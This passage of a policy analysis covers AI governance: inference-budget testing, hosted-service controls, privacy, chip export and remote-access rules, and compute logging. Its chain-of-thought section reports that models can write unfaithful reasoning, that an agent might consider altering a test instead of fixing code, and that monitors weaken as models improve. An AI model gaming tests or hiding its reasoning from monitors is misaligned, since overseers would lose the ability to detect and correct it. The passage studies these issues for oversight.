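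"Evaluation staleness" is the problem most relevant to release rules. A safety test at a fixed inference budget can't show how a model will behave when someone later runs it with a larger one. Caparelli Piochi cites research in which small models with extra inference compute outperformed models 14 times their size. The remaining problem is "reasoning opacity". Some companies hide a model's chain of reasoning from outside auditors, and even a visible chain may not reflect what produced the answer.

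Agents make all three problems worse. Caparelli Piochi imagines a hacking agent built on a model below the compute threshold. The model scores below the level that counts as dangerous when it is tested alone at a standard budget. Given tools to run code and search the web, it can use hundreds of calls to look for weak points, try attacks and read about newly disclosed flaws.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. In the EU, these requirements could become technical annexes to the Code of Practice. Caparelli Piochi argues that none of them needs a research breakthrough. That holds for the first two, but reasoning records are useful only to the extent that they reflect what the model is doing, and the paper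 treats whether they do as an open question.

A limit on each call also doesn't cap the total tokens an agent can use on a task. If each call can use 50,000 tokens and the agent makes 1,000 calls, the task can use 50 million. The declaration should cover the whole task, including any copies of the model working on it in parallel.

### Which budget to test at, and who pays

For a hosted model, the largest budget the operator allows for a task is a reasonable starting point, with a margin for users who open several accounts. For open weights, the relevant figure is what an attacker could afford. At the rental prices used earlier, the 100-billion-parameter example model would cost about $0.30 per million tokens if it ran as efficiently as a training run. Inference uses chips less efficiently, so $3 is a safer guess. At that price, an attacker with $10,000 could buy more than 3 billion tokens,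 over 60 times the 50 million tokens at which models were still improving on AISI's shorter hacking tests.

Regulators can't run every task at that scale, but they can test at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, to see whether the score is still rising, which a single pass or fail at one budget wouldn't show. If the score stops rising, as it did on AISI's medical test, more tokens probably won't reveal much. If it is still rising at the largest budget, regulators should treat it as a minimum and require precautions suited to a somewhat more capable model.

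Running 100 tasks five times each at 100 million tokens would take 50 billion tokens, so the compute for such a test would cost about $150,000 at $3 per million. A frontier model may cost several times as much, and skilled testers cost more again, but large developers can easily pay. Time is a tighter limit, because a model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 11.6 days to write 100 million in sequence, more than half of the 21 days in S.5061. If a fault in the test software ruins the first attempt, there may not be time for another.

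Warner's bill would put part of the cost on taxpayers by offering companies and independent experts subsidised use of a government test centre. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition doesn't stop an evaluator from going easy on a client to win the next contract. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the government revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved models later found to carry unacceptable risks. Charging developers a fee and having the regulator choose the evaluator would remove more of the temptation.

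### When to test again

A test can go out of date even if the weights never change. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, an attacker with the same money can buy ten times as many tokens. A test with a tenfold margin would last little more than a year if prices fell at the pace Epoch AI estimates for a given capability. The price of running a single model probably falls more slowly, because Epoch AI's figure also reflects new, more efficient models. A regulator could require a new test once the price of running the model had fallen by the last test's margin.

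Better tools are harder to track because a new agent program may let the same model finish a task it used to leave unfinished, without using more tokens. The law could require a retest when the operator adds tools, raises the budget for a task or starts offering fine-tuning, or when an outsider demonstrates an ability that the original test missed.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this. An evaluator would have seven days to file a new report after deciding that new information or emerging abilities had made its earlier approval invalid. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time. Both provisions would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Under the bill, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model counts as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment. Officials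 would write the detailed criteria, which could include a large increase in the inference budget.

After a retest of a hosted model, the operator can lower its inference budget, restrict a tool or suspend the service. A retest of an open-weight model can only serve as a warning, so the original test needs to allow for several years of cheaper inference and better tools.

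## Rules on running a model for its users

The operator of a hosted model can refuse or slow down a request as it arrives, or close the customer's account, without changing the model's weights. The developer, the cloud company and the business that builds the product may be three different companies, so a rule on running a model has to specify which of them must act.

### One request through a hosted service

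Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a company's network. The customer may be a security tester the company hired or someone planning a break-in, and both could type the same words.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, studied what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published about their services by May 2026. All four can trace a request to an account but don't necessarily know who is behind it, though Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. A law could require whoever sells access to a model to verify a customer's identity before unlocking advanced hacking abilities. It could also require the customer to show that the owner of the network being tested has agreed to the test.

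The prompt contains the customer's request and usually some instructions from the business that built the product. At this point a law can require that business to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the operator to limit how many tokens the task uses.

A separate program may then screen the prompt, and the company responsible for this check varies. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. Amazon sells a filter that the customer configures, while OpenAI offers a free checking service that the product's builder has to call. Google lets the builder set thresholds for four kinds of harm and adds fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. If a law required "filtering" without saying who must do it, the builder and the provider could each blame the other for a failure.

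Next the model reasons about the task and starts using tools. A rule could require the operator to monitor the written reasoning and run the agent's code in a sandbox. OpenAI provides a sandbox, but the other three companies mostly leave customers to set up their own, so this rule too would need to specify who is responsible for sandboxing.

A filter can check the model's output before the customer sees it. The operator then stores a log. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, although approved customers can exclude their content. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. If an attack was discovered four months later, both companies would already have deleted their ordinary logs. A law could require operators to keep logs longer for the most dangerous abilities.

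### Rules on what users receive

The newest behaviour rule is an EU ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, still lets developers build models that can generate images. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system that is intended to produce the forbidden material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A rule about outputs can therefore lead to work in several phases of a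 model's life, and the provider chooses which ones. People who use a system break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, traces the ban to an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok had briefly produced sexualised pictures of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it would probably still allow the bikini picture.

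Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, but UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the ban's first day.

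Sites built to make such images are the least likely to comply voluntarily, so the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This seems sensible, since there are few app stores and search engines and they have a lot to lose. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

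A grace period for marking AI output ended on the same day. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to start marking synthetic audio, images, video and text, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The mark must be machine-readable. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

China's rules on human-like AI services have applied since July 15, 2026. Users of these services can become dependent on an artificial companion over months of conversation in which no single answer is objectionable. Filters handle this problem badly. To notice it, the operator has to look at a person's whole pattern of use.

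### Rules on who may use how much

Most control rules on a service depend on identity checks, but operators may know little about their customers. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

Ansari suggests learning from banks, which check their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. An international body, the Financial Action Task Force, coordinates the rules for these checks between countries. AI services have no equivalent body, so a customer turned away by providers in one country may find a provider in another.

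Operators already divide customers into tiers, mostly by how much they pay. OpenAI's first paid tier requires $5 in payments and its top tier $1,000. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. These limits help with billing, capacity and abuse, but they are too loose to restrict what a customer can do on one task. Even 30,000 tokens a minute is 43 million a day, and AISI's simulated 32-step attack needed at least 30 million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's limit covers only input.

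A token limit on each task would address the danger more directly, but it would also hinder ordinary work. By May 2026 the best models needed at most 2.5 million tokens for the longest of AISI's shorter hacking exercises, while AISI's usual budget for a software-repair benchmark was 16 million. Any limit low enough to prevent that hacking would also prevent the repairs. High token use is a better reason to review an account than to block a task.

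Access to dangerous abilities should depend mainly on who the customer is and what the work is for. Google has an early version of such a system, in which customers must explicitly agree to special terms before using certain advanced models, including Mythos and Fable. A law could require operators to check, for example, that a customer defends a power grid before removing some of the model's restrictions.

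Incident reports are the last control, and a company has little incentive to file one that may help someone sue it. Ansari cites a proposal to borrow two principles from aviation safety for the AI Act: keep reporting separate from liability, and let an independent body investigate. In the United States, for example, one agency regulates airlines and another investigates crashes. Separating reporting from liability could hurt people harmed by an AI agent, because they may have no other evidence. A law could keep the report out of court while letting victims obtain the logs.

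### How longer reasoning affects these rules

A reasoning model costs more to run and produces more evidence of what it is doing, mostly text that no one requested. The effect on enforcement varies by rule.

| Rule | Effect of longer reasoning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intimate images | Almost none | The operator can check the finished image, however the model produced it |
| Marking and disclosure | None | The duties apply to the output or the conversation as a whole |
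| Human-like services | Mixed | The reasoning may show that the model is trying to keep a user talking, but there is more to review |
| Identity checks | Easier | Heavy users spend enough to justify a check, and fewer companies can afford to serve them |
| Access tiers | Mixed | The reasoning may reveal a task's purpose, but an agent can spread the task over many calls that look harmless |
| Token and spending limits | Mixed | Hard tasks use enough tokens to stand out, but a count for one call can miss most of the work |
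| Incident reports | Mixed | Investigators have more evidence, but it may lie in several places |

The cost advantage won't last long, because reaching any given level of ability gets much cheaper each year. The evidence also helps only if someone keeps it. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent's reasoning is scattered across calls, copies of the model and tool outputs, and that nobody systematically retains all of it.

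Software can keep up with the extra text more easily than people can. By the rule of thumb for inference, a monitoring model with a tenth as many active parameters as the main model adds about 10% to the compute, however long the reasoning is. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous at the earlier service with 100 million answers a day. A monitor that catches nine in ten of these, and wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, would flag about 10,090 a day. If each came to 500 tokens, which takes about a minute and a half to read, 32 people could review them all in an eight-hour day. At 20,000 tokens each, reviewing them would take about 1,260 people.

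In practice, reviewers would read only the passages that the software picked out. That keeps the work manageable, but it means relying on the software to find the important passage as well as the suspicious request.

### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed twenty mechanisms for such rules to see how ready they are. Six monitor what a service is doing, seven verify that the evidence is genuine, and seven restrict what the service or its users can do.

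Ansari included a mechanism only if it appeared in academic work, had evidence from providers, and differed in practice from the others. Ansari then rated each one on a four-point scale, choosing the more cautious rating when in doubt.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial components in use | 15 | Token counts, account identity, output filters, rate limits, suspension of customers |
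| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Confirmation from secure hardware of which model ran |
| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The top rating means that at least one major provider uses the basic technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, providers already offer reports on how a model performed in tests, but no independent party confirms that they are accurate.

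Ansari also rated the twenty mechanisms against developers, operators, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of resources. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state-level user. None was adequate against a state-level operator, though three offered partial protection. Almost all the mechanisms depend on the operator's cooperation, so they suit companies that a government can regulate, but the government can't use them to find out what a hostile state is doing with its own models.

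These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. An engineer from outside the field independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random. He agreed with Ansari on five and rated the other two, signing agents' tool calls and monitoring written reasoning, one step more strictly. Using his ratings would reduce the top group from fifteen mechanisms to thirteen.

Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for the two sets of ratings. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The 0.74 includes partial credit for near misses, and without that credit kappa is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. Nobody checked the ratings of how the mechanisms fare against different opponents, including the finding on state-level operators. A second rater would probably agree with that finding, because it follows from how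 much the mechanisms rely on cooperation.

The evidence on providers comes from keyword searches of their documentation, and it goes out of date quickly. Ansari counted one OpenAI testing service that the company planned to close on November 30.

The survey also covers who could use the mechanisms. Cloud marketplaces have the most main levers, ten of the twenty, because they handle every request sent through them. Google, for instance, runs its own check for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud. Voluntary agreements between companies have only one main lever, openness about a model's reasoning. This is a good argument for putting some legal duties on the marketplaces, although customers may then face two sets of filters and not know which one blocked a request.

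### What a chain of thought can show

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show a provider things its answer leaves out. In the network example, the chain might show the agent treating the job as an authorised test, or noting that the owner probably hasn't agreed to it. An agent whose program fails a test might write that altering the test would be easier than fixing the program. According to Ansari, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards also often show up in the chain.

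Outsiders see less of a model's chain of thought than the provider does. In Ansari's survey, Anthropic lets customers choose the full chain, a summary or neither. OpenAI shows only summaries, and Google shows the full chain in its own console but not to software that calls the model. Publishing full chains would give rivals better material for distillation. Requiring providers to show them to auditors in confidence would avoid that. Caparelli Piochi proposes such access, on request, for high-risk uses.

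The greater difficulty is that the chain can mislead. Ansari relies on Turpin and colleagues, who found that models sometimes write reasoning that misrepresents how they reached an answer. For example, a model might choose an answer because the prompt hinted at it, then write a justification that never mentions the hint.

Caparelli Piochi wants developers to disclose two training methods that may make this worse. In one, the developer rewards individual reasoning steps as well as the result, which can teach the model to write steps that look good to whoever scores them. In the other, the model does part of its reasoning in internal numbers that it never puts into words.

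In November 2026, OpenAI warned that its models get harder to monitor as they improve. The warning deserves weight because the company can read the models' full chains of thought, though monitoring covers more than those chains. Researchers are also trying to monitor a model's internal signals directly, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offers this to customers.

A suspicious chain is therefore a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking one is little evidence that the model is behaving well. Ansari finds chain monitoring adequate only against users with low or moderate resources, and advises regulators not to rely on it against a capable operator. The law should also not punish a company merely for what its model writes in the chain, because that would encourage developers to train away the incriminating words, and the model might still behave as before.

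### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A rule requiring operators to inspect every request would expose all of this to software and some of it to staff. Ansari considers such monitoring legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need. In the earlier example, more than 99% of flagged conversations are harmless, so reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations every day.

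One reply is that many control rules don't require anyone to read the content. An operator can verify a customer, count tokens and enforce a spending limit without looking at a prompt. This answers the objection for identity checks and usage limits, though a record of who used an AI service and when can itself be sensitive. The reply doesn't work for behaviour rules, because nobody can tell whether an image is forbidden without examining it.

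Secure hardware could allow more verification while keeping prompts private. A request would run in a sealed part of the chip, which would confirm to a regulator which model ran. The hardware exists, but providers don't yet offer it in their ordinary model services. Ansari notes that there is also no legal framework yet for requiring it in a form that protects privacy. A regulator who knew which model ran still wouldn't know whether someone had used it to plan an attack.

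Defenders of monitoring add that operators already do much of it. They filter requests and keep logs to prevent abuse, so a law could set limits on a practice that companies now mostly design for themselves. The EU's ban on intimate images takes this approach, since any tracking of misuse has to comply with EU privacy law. This argument is convincing as long as the law limits what operators may keep and who may see it, but it would fail if the government could search the logs for any purpose.

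The best compromise is to inspect more closely where the danger is greater. Software could screen ordinary conversations, with staff reading only those that pass a high threshold for serious harm. Providers could offer the most dangerous abilities only to customers who accept identity checks and let their logs be kept longer. Someone asking about an illness shouldn't have to give up as much privacy as someone who wants a model to attack computer networks.

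### Models on people's own hardware

Ansari concludes that no shared system can monitor a downloaded model on a private computer, where the user can leave out the filters and nobody else holds a log.

Some rules still apply to a company that downloads a model. If it offers the model to the public, it becomes the operator, so it has to tell people they are dealing with AI and comply with the ban on intimate images. A company that uses the model only for its own staff is harder to inspect, but a court can reach its premises, employees and records.

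The European Union's ban also requires publishers of open-weight models to have safeguards that account for foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical changes. A publisher could therefore be liable if its model produces forbidden images in response to a simple prompt, but probably not if someone else retrained the model to do so. If the safeguards fail after release, the publisher must take corrective action that is reasonable given how it distributed the model. Caparelli Piochi proposes that publishers state a model's reasoning budget in the document that accompanies the weights. This would tell users and testers what to expect but wouldn't stop anyone from exceeding the budget.

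The law can mostly act against private individuals only after the harm is done. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so if someone makes intimate images of a neighbour at home, criminal law is likely to matter more than the new ban. The police may learn of the images only if the person shares them.

Longer reasoning makes private use a little easier to control when a task needs a lot of compute. Someone who wants to run thousands of agents will usually have to rent the hardware, and the company renting it out can ask who the customer is. This doesn't help against a person who wants only a few dangerous answers.

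## Rules on chips and data centres, and telling training from inference

A government can count and license chips before anyone has decided which model they will train or run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that many proposals start with chips because outsiders can find large clusters, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can quantify computing power. There are also few manufacturers. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with features below 14 nanometres, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the most advanced production.

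The same chip can be used for training, fine-tuning or inference. A limit on chips therefore affects harmless and dangerous work alike, unless the regulator can find out what the chips are being used for.

### What each phase needs from the hardware

In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same step and then combine their results into one update to the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that update is about 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take 16 seconds, which is too slow if each step takes a few seconds. Developers therefore put the chips close together and join them with much faster links.

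Training methods that need less communication between machines are improving. Ansari cites start-ups that have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so big sites still have an advantage for the biggest runs.

Serving users requires much less coordination between chips than training does. Any group of chips that holds a full copy of the weights can answer requests without exchanging data with other groups, so fast memory matters more than fast links between groups. Three H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have barely enough room for the 100-billion-parameter model, and an operator could place such groups in dozens of cities.

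The largest models are harder to run on scattered hardware. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimates that the biggest models at the end of 2025 had several trillion parameters, that each copy needed several terabytes of fast memory in one tightly linked system to run efficiently, and that serving a flagship model took about a gigawatt of power in total. These estimates are uncertain because companies don't publish parameter counts, but they suggest that only large operators can serve such models well.

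RL needs both kinds of hardware. Most of the chips generate attempts at tasks, much as they would generate answers for customers, while another group scores the results and updates the weights. The generating chips need a fresh copy of the weights only occasionally, and what they send back is mostly text. A developer can therefore spread RL over several sites more easily than pretraining.

| Phase | Links between chips | Location | What outsiders can notice |
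|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very fast across thousands of chips | Usually one site or a few close together | A large, steady power draw for weeks |
| RL | Very fast where the weights change, slower elsewhere | One site or several | A large power draw, but much of the work resembles serving |
| Serving | Very fast within each group of chips | Many sites | The service itself, though not always where it runs |

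Serving a model takes many more chips when it reasons at length. If inference uses chips a tenth as efficiently as training (the guess behind the earlier price of $3 per million tokens), the example service would need about 2,900 H100s to give 100 million short answers a day, and about 117,000 if each answer were 20,000 tokens long. Rules on large quantities of chips used to affect mainly training, but they now also affect anyone who runs a popular reasoning model.

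### How an operator can tell what the chips are doing

A data-centre operator can learn a good deal without reading a customer's code. Billing records show how many chips the customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Meters record power use, and network equipment records traffic between the chips and with the outside world. Counters on the chips show how busy the arithmetic units and the memory are.

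A pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. An inference service exchanges data with users all day, and its load rises when they are awake and falls when they sleep. Its chips' arithmetic units also spend more time waiting for data from memory.

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers had to separate training from other computing work, which is easier than separating a large RL run from a large inference service. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to evade detection, and their accuracy falls when a training run is spread across several providers.

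A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs can still give a regulator mostly false alarms. If a cloud company has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, the classifier would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. The operator could check only large jobs, which would reduce the alarms to a number people could investigate.

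Power use is a cruder signal. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A meter can detect a load of that size, but a climate simulation can produce a similar one. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

RL makes training even harder to tell from inference. Inference can take up more than half of an RL run, so for much of that time most of the chips appear to be serving users. A lack of outside traffic is a clue that they aren't, but a company's own engineers also use models without producing any. A coding agent working for a customer may perform the same calculations as an RL attempt at the same exercise, and a power meter can't show whether the developer later trains on the result.

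Better hardware would help more with measuring how much computation chips do than with identifying its purpose, since even an accurate count of FLOP doesn't reveal what they were for. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine's software can interfere with them. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, which would make the meters harder to impose.

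Two other methods could confirm a developer's account. The first is secure hardware that certifies which program ran, but on the AI chips Ansari describes, it works only for jobs on a single chip. In the second, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, and an inspector repeats a few stretches of the run to check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers haven't yet made this secure and efficient enough for regulators. Ordinary inspections of data centres need no new technology, but inspectors can't visit every site at once.

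### Early proposals to check who rents chips

An operator that can't be sure what a job is can at least find out who is paying for it. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, called on American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. It also required reports on clusters with fast enough networks that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s.

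Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of full speed, so a warning at a tenth of that would come after 7 million H100-hours.

The idea suited a time when only training used so many chips. The example service with long answers would use about 2.8 million chip-hours a day and set off that warning on the third day, without training anything. The provider could then ask what the chips were for, which is still useful, but the answer would come from the customer. Ansari also notes that a customer can divide its work among providers or countries, so that no one provider sees the total.

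### Why chips for inference became contested

The same question about what chips are for arises in American export controls. In October 2022, the first restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China covered chips that combined high processing speed with very fast links to other chips, a combination that pretraining needs. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links. A year later, the Commerce Department changed the parameters, required notice for some chips just below the limit, and required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in restricted countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

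Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). That makes it poor for pretraining, but it can match an H100 at generating tokens one at a time, where speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Selling such a chip to China seemed a reasonable compromise while inference meant short chatbot answers. Once long reasoning improved results and generating attempts became a large part of reinforcement learning, a good inference chip could also help build better models. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

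In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its licensing policy for some chips going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. It came with a cap on volume and checks against unauthorised remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

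Chinese companies could also rent computing power. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The wording didn't clearly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold access to them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

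The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was released on November 16 and took effect three days later. Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad. It also covers chips already installed, if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. Data centres that were already renting chips to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

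Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the size limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across any data centres that share work as a unified whole. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

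That is very small for training. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. For serving users, the same cluster could produce about 26 million short answers a day with the example model, or 650,000 answers of 20,000 tokens. The limit is low enough to restrict a large service as well as a training run, and BIS says it is concerned with "training or running" advanced models. Because the limit applies to both uses, in most cases nobody has to prove which one a customer is doing, and BIS avoids the hardest measurement problem.

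TPP is still better suited to measuring training than inference, because it ignores memory. About 5,000 H20s have the same total TPP as 760 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth. A limit meant to restrict inference would work better if it counted both TPP and memory bandwidth.

The rule relies heavily on suppliers checking their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should keep records of the data centre's checks, including who directly or indirectly owns the companies that rent from it. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when a middleman rents the chips and uses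 them to train or supply models for a restricted company.

As an exception, companies don't need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest content such as videos or products. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate content. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a popular short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance needs recommender systems but also develops AI models. To enforce the exception's limits, BIS would have to distinguish inference that recommends content from inference that generates it, and Ansari's survey of monitoring methods includes none tested for that purpose.

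ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI compute. Among clusters that can train the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Both figures come from ChinaTalk's own model, and it calls them illustrative. In April, it estimated the share of all compute at more than a third. Most of the overseas capacity it can link to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which should make that part fairly easy to inspect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

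The effect depends on how much of this compute the rule stops. ChinaTalk expects each ten percentage points stopped to put the growth of China's frontier compute a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. Chips have already reached Chinese companies through intermediaries that looked harmless. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Officials will judge licence applications case by case without published criteria, so they could grant many or almost none.

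The legal basis is also in doubt. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that supplying Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. A data-centre operator that relied on the old advice would have a strong complaint, and a court might agree.

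The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but nobody had enforced. This makes the controls on computing power more important, although a small group using a stolen model for a few dangerous tasks needs far fewer than 760 H100s.

### Logging compute by purpose

The companies themselves know what their chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI developers log this, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow the development of more capable AI.

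The company would record each job in a database, with its chip type, its chip-hours, who started it and which model it used. The database would have separate entries for research, inference for customers, inference inside the company, and monitoring. RL attempts would count as internal inference. For any inference, the company would have to record whether the output feeds into training, which outside signals can't reveal. If an agent starts other jobs, the database would link them to that agent.

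Software and staff then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count work as "capabilities" research if it has any such effect, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experimenting with better algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and running all internal inference that supports these. Every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its compute, with an estimate of the error. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capabilities category.

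The next step is to move compute from capabilities research to other uses. The table shows their invented example of a company before and after this change. The 1% is what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
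| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This would cost a company much less than switching its chips off. Anthropic doesn't have enough capacity for its customers, so it could sell them much of what it took from research. Customers would get more or longer answers from existing models while work on the next ones slowed down. On the group's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster and should be used to negotiate something more durable.

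How well the cap slows development depends on how accurate the logs are. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to mislabel work. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this system is a proposal and the figure doesn't come from a trial. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a developer with a 15% cap could use 21% of its compute on capabilities, 40% more than the cap allows. The slowdown would then be weaker but still useful.

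Dean and Larsen also admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. Their broad definition is harder to exploit, but it puts some valuable safety research under the cap, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. They suggest starting with the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, then moving to financial disclosures, where false statements are riskier for the company. The second step matters because California's maximum penalty is tiny compared with what a company like Anthropic spends on compute.

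Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule to slow AI research, including a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally, needs logs like these. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This argument is persuasive for rules about what a company does in private, but a rule about the content of a public service doesn't need a full account of the company's chips.

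Fist, Khan and colleagues are more hesitant about moving compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they support shifting resources away from the riskiest research only once AI research done by AI passes a danger threshold, and they aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the downsides. But they want governments to develop the means of verification now, because otherwise the option won't exist later.

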